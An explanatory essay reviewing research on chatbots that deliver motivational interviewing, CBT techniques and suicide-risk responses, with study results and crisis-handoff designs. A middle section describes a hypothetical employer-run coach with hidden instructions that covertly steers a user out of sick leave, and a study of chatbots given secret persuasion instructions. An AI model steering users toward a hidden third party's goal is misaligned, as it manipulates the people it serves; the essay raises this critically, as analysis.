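Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on 26 of the 34 transcripts, even though the ranking penalised long replies. Two other psychiatrists tried to pick out the AI versions of the handcrafted transcripts. They were right 56% of the time, less than the 67% they would have scored by labelling every transcript as AI.

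The models wrote all these replies to patients whose words were already fixed. At each turn, the model saw the psychiatrist's conversation with the patient so far, wrote one reply, and then saw the patient's answer to the psychiatrist. One patient said that his father used to drink spirits straight in the morning. The psychiatrist asked, "No dilution?" and the patient answered, "No, nothing." One model instead wrote a two-line reflection about the father crossing a line, and in its transcript the patient's "No, nothing" follows that reflection. Because no patient responded to a model, the benchmark can't show whether the models would have drawn out change talk.

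In Magill and colleagues' analysis, the share of complex reflections had a correlation of only .05 with clients' share of change talk, and the reflection-to-question ratio had no significant correlation with it (.03). The rise from 39% to 96% is therefore a large improvement in style, but it predicts very little about what patients would say and even less about how much they would drink.

Jha and colleagues warn that the models' lead on real sessions may be a "measurement artefact", because the scoring credits a complex reflection from a model but not a well-timed "yeah" from a counsellor. The psychiatrist also made the most statements that affirmed the client, emphasised their freedom to choose or sought their collaboration. The researchers consider such statements central to MI, and most of the models made few of them. One of the two coders was the psychiatrist who had written the human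 lines in the handcrafted transcripts, so she may have recognised her own work. The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher, but the scores would not predict behaviour any better.

### Clients who answer back

A better test uses a client who reacts to the counsellor. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated smokers from transcripts of 83 real smokers. Ordinary simulated clients had access to their whole profile from the start. A stricter version revealed a reason for or against quitting only when the counsellor asked for it, and gave up on a counsellor who kept pressing for a commitment too early.

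Three AI counsellors then tried to get each client to commit to a next step. One had instructions to be confrontational, and another, MI-Evoke, was a version of MIBot with extra guidance on evoking.

| Counsellor | Share of complex reflections with strict clients | Ordinary clients who committed | Strict clients who committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 68% | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot | 96% | 94% | 23% |
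| MI-Evoke | 86% | 100% | 99% |

The ordinary simulated clients were so agreeable that even a bullying counsellor could talk most of them into quitting. With the strict clients, the bully's share of complex reflections was still well above the "good" threshold, and the counsellor with the highest share lost more than three-quarters of its clients. MI-Evoke's 99% needs some discounting because it received the same running signals that determined whether a simulated client was ready. The strict clients also follow rules that Zhu and colleagues took from MI theory, so they can expose a chatbot that does MI badly but can't show that MI works, since the simulator is built on the assumption that it does.

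Ali and colleagues tested MIBot on 106 people, recruited online, who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. They paid the smokers to talk to the chatbot and had them rate their attitudes to quitting from 0 to 10. The conversations lasted about 19 minutes. A second model checked each reply before the smoker saw it, and had MIBot rewrite anything that might encourage harm, including smoking.

| Rating | Before | Straight after | One week later |
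|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in being able to quit | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 (change not significant) |

The 1.7-point gain in confidence is encouraging, because confidence predicts later success in quitting. Confidence rose in about 60% of the smokers and fell in about 14%. But the study had no control group, and there are good reasons to expect a rise without MI. The researchers had picked these 106 from 159 smokers mainly because their confidence was low, and people who score unusually low one week tend to score closer to their normal level the next. Being paid to think about quitting for twenty minutes may also raise confidence, since it rose even with the same researchers' earlier "thank you" chatbot. Greater confidence also doesn't guarantee that smokers will quit, and their readiness to quit hardly changed.

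MIBot followed the method. An automated coder rated 98% of what it said as consistent with motivational interviewing. Change talk, or statements in favour of quitting, made up 59% of what smokers said for or against quitting, compared with 53% in a set of good human demonstrations. Smokers rated MIBot's empathy 42 out of 50, while nurses in another study received an average of 46. Two-thirds of the smokers found the conversation helpful.

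*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot called Aimi. Before each reply, Aimi checks which of the four MI processes the conversation has reached, picks a suitable strategy and then writes its answer. The study compared Aimi with a human coach who had recently trained in MI and with a scripted chatbot that offered fixed answers to click. Eighteen adults in Singapore had text conversations about exercise with all three.

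| Typical score | Aimi | Novice coach | Scripted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Share of complex reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Overall rating of the coach (1 to 7) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

Aimi scored higher than the coach on change talk and on both reflection measures, but only the difference in change talk was statistically significant. Participants' own ratings of the three conversations did not differ significantly overall. The researchers had asked everyone to play someone inactive, but 12 of the 18 participants already met the guidelines for physical activity, which may have made it easier for them to say they wanted to exercise more.

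The study also lacked several other controls. One expert coded all the transcripts, and the order of the three conversations depended partly on when the coach was free. The coach typically took 38 seconds to reply, while Aimi took 5. The longer wait annoyed participants and probably revealed which one was human. The researchers did not measure whether anyone exercised more afterwards. The study shows that a structured chatbot can produce recognisable MI and can match a beginner who has to coach by typing.

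The participants' complaints may be more useful to a developer than the scores. One said Aimi "repeated my sentences all the time", and another said it offered "too many questions instead of really offering a suggestion". Even when that participant asked for a suggestion, Aimi phrased it as a question. MI allows advice if the client wants it, so a chatbot that withholds advice from someone who has asked for it is following the style too rigidly.

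The missing evidence is a randomised trial that compares an MI chatbot with a simpler one and then checks who has stopped smoking or drinking. Ali and colleagues plan a trial against a simpler digital programme. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) mentions a 2024 randomised trial by Bricker and colleagues in which a chatbot that used a language model had promising results for quitting smoking. However, the paper does not identify that chatbot as an MI counsellor, so the trial may provide little evidence about MI itself.

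### Who chose the goal

Martin chose to talk about his weeknight drinking. His counsellor then steered him towards something he had said he wanted, and he can drop that goal next week. In a chatbot, somebody else may have done the focusing before the conversation began. Aimi works from a document in which the developer sets out the target behaviour. If a user brings up something else, such as stress at work during a session about exercise, in an example from Shenoi and colleagues, Aimi acknowledges it and steers them back. This is mostly harmless for a user who downloaded an exercise coach, and Aimi can return to evoking if the user changes their mind about a goal during planning. But stress at work might be why they have stopped exercising, and a human coach could decide to talk about that instead.

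The problem is more serious when whoever set the goal gains from it. Suppose Martin's employer gives staff a "resilience coach" with hidden instructions to reduce sick leave. Martin writes that he is exhausted and thinking of taking a fortnight off. The coach briefly reflects his exhaustion, then asks what he values about his job and how he has got through hard times before. Martin talks himself into going to work on Monday. Every reply could score highly for fidelity to motivational interviewing, and Martin would remember the decision as his own.

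That is why hidden goals are a particular worry in MI. If the coach had told Martin not to take sick leave, he could have questioned its reasons. Instead, the coach steered him by choosing which of his remarks to pick up, so the arguments are his own and he never sees the questions it didn't ask. The New Zealand trial suggests that this kind of steering can affect behaviour, so it isn't safe to assume that a biased coach would have no effect.

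Users can choose goals that harm them. Someone with anorexia may ask a chatbot to strengthen their motivation to eat less, and they will offer plenty of change talk. A counsellor would discover the problem through assessment and refuse to pursue the goal. A model instructed to support whatever change the user wants could follow the method correctly and still make the illness worse.

Research on political persuasion gives some idea of how much hidden steering can achieve. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to get used to for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with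 a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and 40% of its users never saw it express a view on the subject. The other users' opinions also changed little, probably because it mentioned the subject only in passing. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

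The experiment did not test motivational interviewing (MI), and its result is less reassuring when applied to a coaching app. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to mention money or work, whereas a quit-smoking or resilience coach discusses its target in almost every conversation. The chatbot also made its own arguments, which users could notice and resent, while MI mostly uses arguments that users make themselves.

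A smaller test in the same project comes closer to the coaching case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. One task moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The topic was different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but this was about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. Hidden steering seems to work better once people are talking about the subject, as they would be with a coach. Nobody has shown that MI would add to the effect.

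In human counselling, informed consent and an agreed goal guard against this kind of steering. A chatbot can offer a reasonable substitute for both by saying at the start what it is trying to change and who chose that goal, asking whether the user shares it, and accepting a refusal. If an employer or insurer set the goal, the user should know before revealing anything. The resilience coach could tell Martin, "Your employer set me up to help reduce sick leave. I can talk about that, or about whether you need the time off." He might then decide to ask his doctor instead.

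## Questions, challenge, teaching and planning

After a good motivational interview, Martin may want to stop drinking on weeknights but not know how. He then needs more practical help, such as questioning a belief that makes it harder to stop, learning what alcohol does to his sleep, or planning a small first step. Most of the techniques for this are central to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which people learn to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going.

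### What goes in and what should come out

| Technique | What goes in | What should come out | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | A gap in what the helper knows | Detail that affects what the helper does next | The helper using the answer |
| Socratic questioning | One specific belief, and what the person has seen that bears on it | A belief that fits the evidence better | Picking a belief that matters and that evidence can change |
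| Teaching | An accurate account of how a problem maintains itself | The person recognises the cycle in their own week | The account being true of this person |
| Skill practice | Something the person can try now | A first attempt, then a better one | Feedback on the attempt |
| Planning | A goal and an ordinary week | One step with a day, a time and a place | Somebody asking how it went |

Socratic questioning is the hardest of these to do well. The therapist helps a person examine a belief by asking about it, without telling them it is wrong. Suppose Martin won't ring his sister because he believes she would hang up on him. The questions might go like this:

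1. How sure is he? About 90%.
2. What makes him think so? She hasn't rung for three weeks.
3. Does anything count against it? She stayed on the line even when he rang her drunk and shouted.
4. What else could explain her silence? She may be waiting for an apology.
5. How sure is he now, and how could he find out? About 50%, and he could send a short apology and see what she does.

The therapist doesn't know the answers in advance. If the client's sister hung up on him last time, the third question should bring that out, and the plan should change. A therapist who has already decided that she will be pleased to hear from him is just using the questions to argue with him. The method also requires a belief that can change in response to evidence, so it suits a prediction about a phone call better than a delusion about microphones.

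Teaching often means describing a vicious circle. Alcohol gets Martin to sleep, wakes him at four and leaves him tired, so the next evening he wants a drink even more. Avoiding his sister works similarly. Not ringing her brings relief, but he never finds out how she would have reacted, so he stays afraid of her reaction. A model can explain both circles clearly but could still be wrong about Martin, who may wake at four because a baby is crying upstairs.

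Text works better for practising some skills than others. A model can play the sister while Martin rehearses his apology, and suggest a better opening line. It is less useful for slow breathing, because it can't detect whether he is breathing out fully or doing the exercise at all.

"Drink less" is a goal, while "On Tuesday at six I'll eat at the café by the station" is a plan. Next week his counsellor will ask whether he went. If he didn't, she may learn that eating alone in public embarrasses him, and they can try something smaller. Without that second conversation, planning is just advice with a date attached. (Safety planning, which prepares someone for a suicidal crisis, also sets out specific steps, but a mistake there can cost a life.)

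### Why a workbook can do some of this

A workbook can describe the sleep cycle as well as a therapist can. Readers can fill in blanks with details from their own week and skip the exercises that don't fit. An online course can do the same, often with a therapist who sends written comments. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) describes internet-based CBT as an effective alternative to face-to-face therapy, but one limited by the time therapists spend reading and replying.

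A model may be able to write some of those comments. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a study of online CBT for social anxiety in which some participants got feedback from AI and others from a human. Participants expected to improve more with human feedback, but social anxiety fell almost as much with AI feedback. Everybody got feedback, so the study can't show whether people need it. It does suggest that who gives the feedback matters less once a good programme has set the exercises.

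Conversation may also add less than expected, even when it keeps people engaged for longer. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, randomly assigned 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use either a generative CBT app called Limbic Care or PDF workbooks. People engaged with the app 2.4 times as much and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but after six weeks it was only as effective as the workbooks. Some people in both groups would have recovered anyway, so the result doesn't show how much either one helped.

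Older chatbots provide more evidence about help without a therapist, because most of them are closer to interactive workbooks than to ChatGPT. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,301 participants. Eight of the ten chatbots chose their replies from an existing stock. Their exercises included teaching, relaxation, questioning unhelpful thoughts and behavioural activation, which means scheduling worthwhile activities to counter the withdrawal that comes with depression.

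The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, although five of the ten trials compared them with a book or e-book rather than a waiting list. They had no detectable effect on anxiety (0.03). *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises an earlier review of 32 trials, which found an effect of 0.29 on both depression and generalised anxiety. The evidence of a benefit is therefore stronger for depression than for anxiety. People can get some benefit from these techniques, at least for a few weeks, without a therapist in the conversation or a program that can discuss any topic.

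These programmes have an advantage over a general assistant because someone has already decided what comes next. Martin doesn't have to know that behavioural activation exists, because the programme introduces it in week three, whereas a general assistant would have to generate the suggestion itself.

### Ten moves and three models

Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do think of it in *Move by Move*. Most of the team work at Sword Health, a digital health company. They divided what therapists do into ten "moves". Five licensed psychologists who had not helped design the categories labelled every therapist turn in 19 human transcripts of CBT and related therapies, and also labelled 36 simulated sessions.

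The team then used an automatic classifier to compare human clinicians with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. The classifier agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other. In one test, the models saw a human session up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the other, they ran whole sessions with a simulated client.

The table shows the share of turns that contained each move, and a turn can contain more than one. Agreement is on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

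| Move | Psychologists' agreement | Human clinicians | Models continuing a human's session | Models leading a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 0.71 | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Reflecting, validating or summarising | 0.65 | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
| Practising a skill | 0.59 | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Planning an action | 0.59 | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Teaching | 0.58 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
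| Setting a goal | 0.58 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Interpreting | 0.45 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Challenging | 0.34 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Checking how the session is going | 0.33 | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Supporting change | 0.19 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

The models asked far more questions than the clinicians did. Baldo and colleagues often saw clinicians move on to something practical once a client had given plenty of detail, while the model kept asking about the same topic. For example, after Martin had described his Tuesday evenings in full, a model might ask about his Wednesdays.

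This seems to contradict the Reddit study described earlier, in which at most 11% of the models' replies asked the person anything. The instructions probably account for much of the difference. Baldo and colleagues told their models to write no more than two sentences and to do one thing per turn: "ask a question, OR reflect, OR propose a focus". The list leaves out teaching and skill practice, and two sentences leave little room to explain something like a sleep cycle, so the prompt may also account for some of the missing teaching. An ordinary assistant that writes five paragraphs has the opposite problem of explaining too much and asking too little.

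The prompt doesn't explain the drop in skill practice as easily, because the models followed the same rules in both tests. They practised skills almost as often as clinicians when continuing a human's session (7.6%) but almost never when leading their own (0.3%). They carried on with a breathing exercise that a clinician had begun, but hardly ever began one themselves. The team based the simulated clients' problems on the topics in the human transcripts, so a different mix of problems is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Martin would probably get to rehearse his phone call only if he asked, and people new to therapy don't know what to ask for.

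The models used challenge slightly more often than the clinicians, but this is very weak evidence that they did it well. The psychologists agreed poorly on which turns were challenges, and a question that exposes Martin's key assumption counts the same as one that queries a passing remark.

The team also tried giving the models the moves as tools, which are functions a model can call. Before each reply, the model had to pick a move and call the matching tool. This needs no retraining and roughly halved the models' average distance from the human pattern. When continuing human sessions, the models asked questions in 44% of turns, down from 64%, and reflected or validated in 36%, up from 18%. The chance that at least one of four attempts at a turn matched a move most of the psychologists had seen in the clinician's reply rose from 55% to 63%. When one psychologist was enough, it rose from 66%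 to 73%. Putting the same descriptions of the moves into the system prompt had little effect.

Even with the tools, skill practice made up only 1.9% of turns in model-led sessions, although the option was always available. A developer who wants a model to teach and practise skills may have to schedule these activities, as a workbook does.

*Move by Move* describes what models do and doesn't measure whether anybody got better. The human pattern isn't necessarily the right target either, because the clinicians could see the people they were speaking to, and some of the transcripts are training demonstrations. How often a therapist reflects barely predicts how clients do, so reflecting as often as a human doesn't by itself make a model more helpful. Sword Health would also benefit commercially from a method that makes models look more like clinicians, although the paper warns against treating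 a closer match as a sign of competence or safety.

### Scoring whole sessions of CBT

Counting a therapist's moves doesn't measure how well the therapist makes them. The Cognitive Therapy Scale is meant to measure this, with a maximum of 66 points and a usual threshold of 40 for acceptable competence. Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, used it to score a chatbot that gave 65 young adults one session each. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, adds that these were university students with mild or moderate problems, such as anxiety about presentations, and that the sessions lasted 30 minutes. A second model tracked the time and signalled the chatbot when to move to the next phase.

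The chatbot reached the threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists across earlier studies.

| Human studies used for comparison | Difference between chatbot and humans, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.30 lower |
| The 6 of high quality | 0.08 lower (not significant) |
| The 5 of medium quality | 0.52 higher |

Human therapists must have scored much higher in the remaining six studies, so most of their lead comes from the weakest research. This doesn't show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist, because the human scores came from different clients, problems and raters, and the graduate students who scored the chatbot knew it was a chatbot.

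The chatbot beat the human average on general skills such as empathy and collaboration. It was weaker at the skills Socratic questioning depends on, which are identifying key beliefs, guiding people to discover things for themselves, and adapting the method to the person. In an older study, *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?*, Hodson and Williamson (2024) similarly concluded that models could make reasonable suggestions for spotting and rewording unhelpful thoughts but should not lead CBT. A model can give Martin a balanced thought about his sister in two seconds, but the five questions take longer because he has to remember the drunken phone call himself.

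Planning may be easier to get right. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, had ten psychotherapists rate 48 sessions between a GPT-4o chatbot and simulated users, and the chatbot carried out behavioural activation reliably in every phase. But simulated users don't have to carry out the plan, and plans usually fail at that stage, for example when someone cancels a walk because it's raining and they feel awful.

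Adding software to a model can also raise its scores. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) tested a product from Limbic, the company behind Limbic Care, that adds a layer of clinical reasoning to a general model. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, they had 227 people talk to a plain model, a model with the added layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Models with the layer scored 43% higher than plain ones, and also higher than the human therapists.

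Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, from a study that compared ChatGPT with a psychiatrist experienced in CBT. Both results can be right, since this study tested an ordinary chatbot and the other a specialised system, and a skilled psychiatrist is harder to outperform than an average therapist. Both studies rated the therapy, not the patients' recovery.

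Rollwage and colleagues do report recovery in the second part of their study, of 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. Of those with the most exposure to the added layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. The comparison wasn't randomised. The layer is most active in structured sessions, so the heavy users were largely people who did the structured work, and they may have been more motivated or less ill to begin with. Some also had a human therapist through the NHS.

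### Trials that measured symptoms

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults to Therabot or a waiting list. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. (Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) mentions 106 people, which is probably the number who got the chatbot.) Symptoms fell 0.63 to 0.90 standard deviations more in the Therabot group, according to *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*.

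These effects are large for a chatbot, but a waiting list is easy to outperform. People on it know they are getting no treatment, and those using the chatbot may improve partly because they expect to or because they have something to do each day. Staff also reviewed Therabot's messages after it sent them and could contact a participant if a message was unsafe, so the trial tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians. Heinz and colleagues don't claim the result extends to other products. In Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), they say existing companion chatbots are "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

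A small trial provides the most direct evidence about general assistants. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared ordinary ChatGPT with a therapy chatbot called ChatMind and with no treatment. ChatMind uses solution-focused therapy, which helps people define a goal and find a small step towards it. The 147 participants were adults who weren't in psychiatric treatment. The chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks, and the ChatGPT users were told to talk to it as if it were an AI therapist. The table gives each chatbot's effect compared with no treatment, in standard deviations.

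| Measure | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9 questionnaire) | 0.47 lower | 0.44 lower |
| Depression (severity and effect on daily life) | 0.25 lower (not significant) | 0.12 lower (not significant) |
| Anxiety | 0.37 lower (not significant) | 0.27 lower (not significant) |
| Wellbeing | 0.12 higher (not significant) | 0.20 higher (not significant) |

Both chatbots improved one of the two depression scores by about 2.5 points out of 27, less than the roughly 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues estimate is the smallest change patients would notice. Neither chatbot did better than the other on any measure, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. More than a third of each group did not fill in the final questionnaire. Only 39% of ChatMind users finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT users, which suggests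 that structure can put people off as well as help them.

No staff appear to have monitored these conversations. ChatMind automatically referred people who mentioned suicide or self-harm to a helpline, and the researchers relied on ChatGPT's own protections. The researchers recorded no safety incidents, which is reassuring but not surprising among 104 chatbot users who weren't in treatment.

The trial is mildly encouraging for general assistants, although its participants had a schedule, a purpose and two reminder emails a week, which somebody who opens ChatGPT at one in the morning does not have. But *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) describes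 what seems to be the same trial. People with access to a chatbot do not necessarily use it regularly, and a benefit that shows after three weeks may not last a year.

Pooled results are just as unsettled. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combined 11 trials with 2,220 participants and found an average reduction in depression of 0.46 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from a large benefit to a slight harm. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots that select prepared replies had the most reliable effect on depression. The effect of generative chatbots may be large but wasn't statistically significant. Newer models should be better at conversation, but nobody has yet shown that this reduces depression.

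These trials also tested whole packages of techniques. ChatGPT without a therapy script did about as well as ChatMind with one, so the benefit could have come from planning, from feeling heard, or from sitting down three times a week to think about a problem. People already benefit from programmes that rely on teaching and planning and have no therapist, which is a better argument that these two techniques transfer. Socratic questioning has weaker support because it depends most on the skills that the chatbot in Herbener and colleagues' study lacked.

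### Exposure and interpretation

Exposure means facing something one fears, in planned steps, to learn that it is bearable or that the feared result doesn't happen. Some exposure can work as self-help. One of the scripted chatbots in Yuan and colleagues' review included exposure exercises in an eight-week programme for people with a bowel disorder who also had anxiety or depression. Ringing his sister would be a small exposure for Martin, and a model could reasonably help him work up to it, starting with a text.

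In exposure to a traumatic memory, the person deliberately goes through the event in detail, often several times, while a therapist watches for signs that they are losing touch with the present. The therapist can slow down, stop, or stay with them until they are calm enough to go home. A model that receives only text would miss most of these signs, and if the person closed the app while most distressed, nobody would know. Therabot, ChatMind and Yuan and colleagues' ten chatbots all treated other problems, so their results can't justify using a model for this technique. Until somebody has tested model-led exposure with clinicians standing by, a model should leave it to them. It can still explain what trauma therapy involves and help the person find a therapist.

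The greater danger may be that a model starts exposure by accident. The prompt in *Move by Move* told models to "dig into specifics" and explore underlying emotions, and the models were already inclined to ask one question after another. A user who mentions an assault could relive it because the model keeps asking for a little more detail. If someone wants to tell their story, the model can listen and respond to what they choose to say without asking what happened next.

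Deep interpretation should also wait. A therapist might eventually suggest that Martin pushes his sister away before she can leave him, as his wife did. This could be an insight, but as with an overambitious reflection, Martin can't correct a claim about a motive he isn't aware of. His counsellor could at least check it against months of sessions and discuss it with her supervisor. Models seem too ready to interpret when they lead sessions. They did it in 14.3% of turns, about four times the rate of the human clinicians, and offering them the moves as tools made no difference. The category also includes modest guesses about everyday habits, so not all of these interpretations were deep. But even experts find it hard to tell where interpretation begins, as the psychologists' agreement of 0.45 shows.

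*Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* proposes that a model gather information and suggest possible explanations of a person's difficulties, while a therapist judges, among other things, whether the person's account is reliable. The paper presents this as a set of ideas to test. The arrangement might work well in a clinic, but a general assistant has no therapist to pass its suggestions to, so it should keep to patterns that the user can check. For example, it could say, "You've said twice that you put off ringing her after you've had a drink. Does that happen a lot?" The user can answer that from recent experience.

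## Assessing risk and responding to a crisis

Before choosing any of these techniques, a clinician tries to find out whether it would help or harm this person. Suppose Martin says he is tired all the time and can't be bothered with anything. His counsellor asks about his age, his health, who he lives with and what he has already tried. She considers possible causes of the tiredness, such as drinking, depression or an underactive thyroid. Then she rules out techniques that could make him worse. Scheduling activities helps many people with depression, but if Martin has just had two weeks of hardly sleeping and spending wildly, he may have bipolar disorder, and a busier diary could be bad for him.

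A model can ask most of the same questions, but text hides much of what a clinician would use to check the answers.

| What a clinician gathers | Why it matters if Martin may be suicidal | What a model gets from text |
|---|---|---|
| Past attempts and self-harm | They predict suicide better than anything else | Whatever he chooses to say |
| Voice, face and movement | A flat voice can contradict "I'm fine" | Nothing |
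| Signs of drink or drugs | He may act on impulse, or need a doctor first | A few typing errors, perhaps |
| Records and medication | They show earlier crises and what helped | Whatever he remembers and types |
| What relatives report | His sister may have seen something he denies | Nothing |
| Change since last week | He may have stopped mentioning people or plans | Stored notes, in some products |

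Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, note that most AI systems have no access to a person's past attempts. A therapist can ask about a client's history and see her face, but sometimes the chatbot has information that the therapist lacks. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

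### Why clinicians don't rely on prediction

Even with all this information, trained people predict suicide badly. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would kill themselves over the next couple of years (quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz). A clinician who predicted suicide for the whole group would be wrong about the other 96 or 97. Wrongly labelling someone "low-risk" is more dangerous, because they may have hidden their intentions and may act on them soon afterwards. Risk can also rise and fall within a single conversation.

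Clinicians use structured questions, most notably the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, to describe how serious the danger is now in terms the next clinician will understand. These questions can't predict who will die by suicide, so clinicians rely on steps that are worth taking even when a prediction is wrong. They ask directly about suicide, agree a safety plan with the person, reduce the person's access to lethal means, and follow up.

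Suppose Martin types, "I've been putting my sleeping tablets aside. It's nothing, I just like knowing they're there."

A model can ask Martin "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" as well as anyone can. It can then ask whether he has a plan, has tried before or has anyone with him. The QPR (Question, Persuade, and Refer) programme teaches members of the public to ask such questions, so asking them doesn't require a clinician. Judging the answer is harder. If Martin says "no", a counsellor might hear him hesitate, but a model has only the word. It should treat the tablets as a reason for concern even if he denies any intention of killing himself.

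Safety planning transfers in part. A safety plan is a short personal guide that lists a person's warning signs, what helps them cope, whom they can contact and how to make their surroundings safer. A model can ask a user about each of these in turn and write up the answers. But it can't find out whether a listed friend would answer the phone at one in the morning, and the user may list people they don't intend to call. People also make better plans when they feel steadier, so a model shouldn't start a long planning exercise when someone is most distressed.

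Reducing access to means usually needs another person. If the danger can pass within hours, keeping the tablets out of reach during those hours could save Martin's life. A model can ask where they are and suggest that he give them to a neighbour tonight, but somebody has to take them. If he says he has thrown them away, the model can't check.

Following up also needs a person, or at least a service that makes contact first. Martin's counsellor can ring tomorrow and act if he doesn't answer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that the company was researching how a model could still respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. This would help if Martin came back, but an assistant that waits for users to write would not notice if he didn't.

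### What a handoff delivers

Some of these steps need a human helper, so handing the person over to one is probably the most important part of a model's response. "Referring someone for help" can mean several things, which differ in what they require and what help the person gets.

| Handoff | What it requires | What Martin gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline number | The right number for his country, and Martin willing to ring it | A trained listener, if he rings and somebody answers |
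| Connection to a human | A service with someone free, and Martin's agreement | A trained listener now, ideally one who already knows why he needs help |
| Contact with a trusted person | Somebody who agreed in advance, and a way to detect danger | Somebody who knows him and might come round, but may have no training |

A hotline number is the easiest help to provide, and the product doesn't need to know who Martin is. In Claude, a separate detection system displays a banner, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. The banner points to helplines in the user's location and to a five-minute safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit. Anthropic shares nothing from the chat with the helplines or Koko, so Martin keeps his privacy but has to explain everything again.

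Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, describe a "one-touch" panel in Google's Gemini that lets a user call, text or chat with a crisis hotline and stays available for the rest of the conversation. Martin no longer has to find a number and dial it, which may matter a great deal to someone exhausted and ashamed. But he still has to press the button and tell his story from the beginning. In a warm handoff between humans, the first helper stays with him, introduces him and explains the problem. Google also promised $30 million over three years to help hotlines increase their capacity, which is sensible, because the button is much less useful if people then have to wait in a queue.

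ChatGPT can contact someone Martin knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that works in five steps:

1. Martin nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. An automated system later flags a conversation that suggests a serious danger of self-harm.
3. ChatGPT tells Martin that it may alert his contact, and suggests how he could start that conversation himself.
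4. Trained staff review the case, aiming to take less than an hour.
5. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message asking them to check on him.

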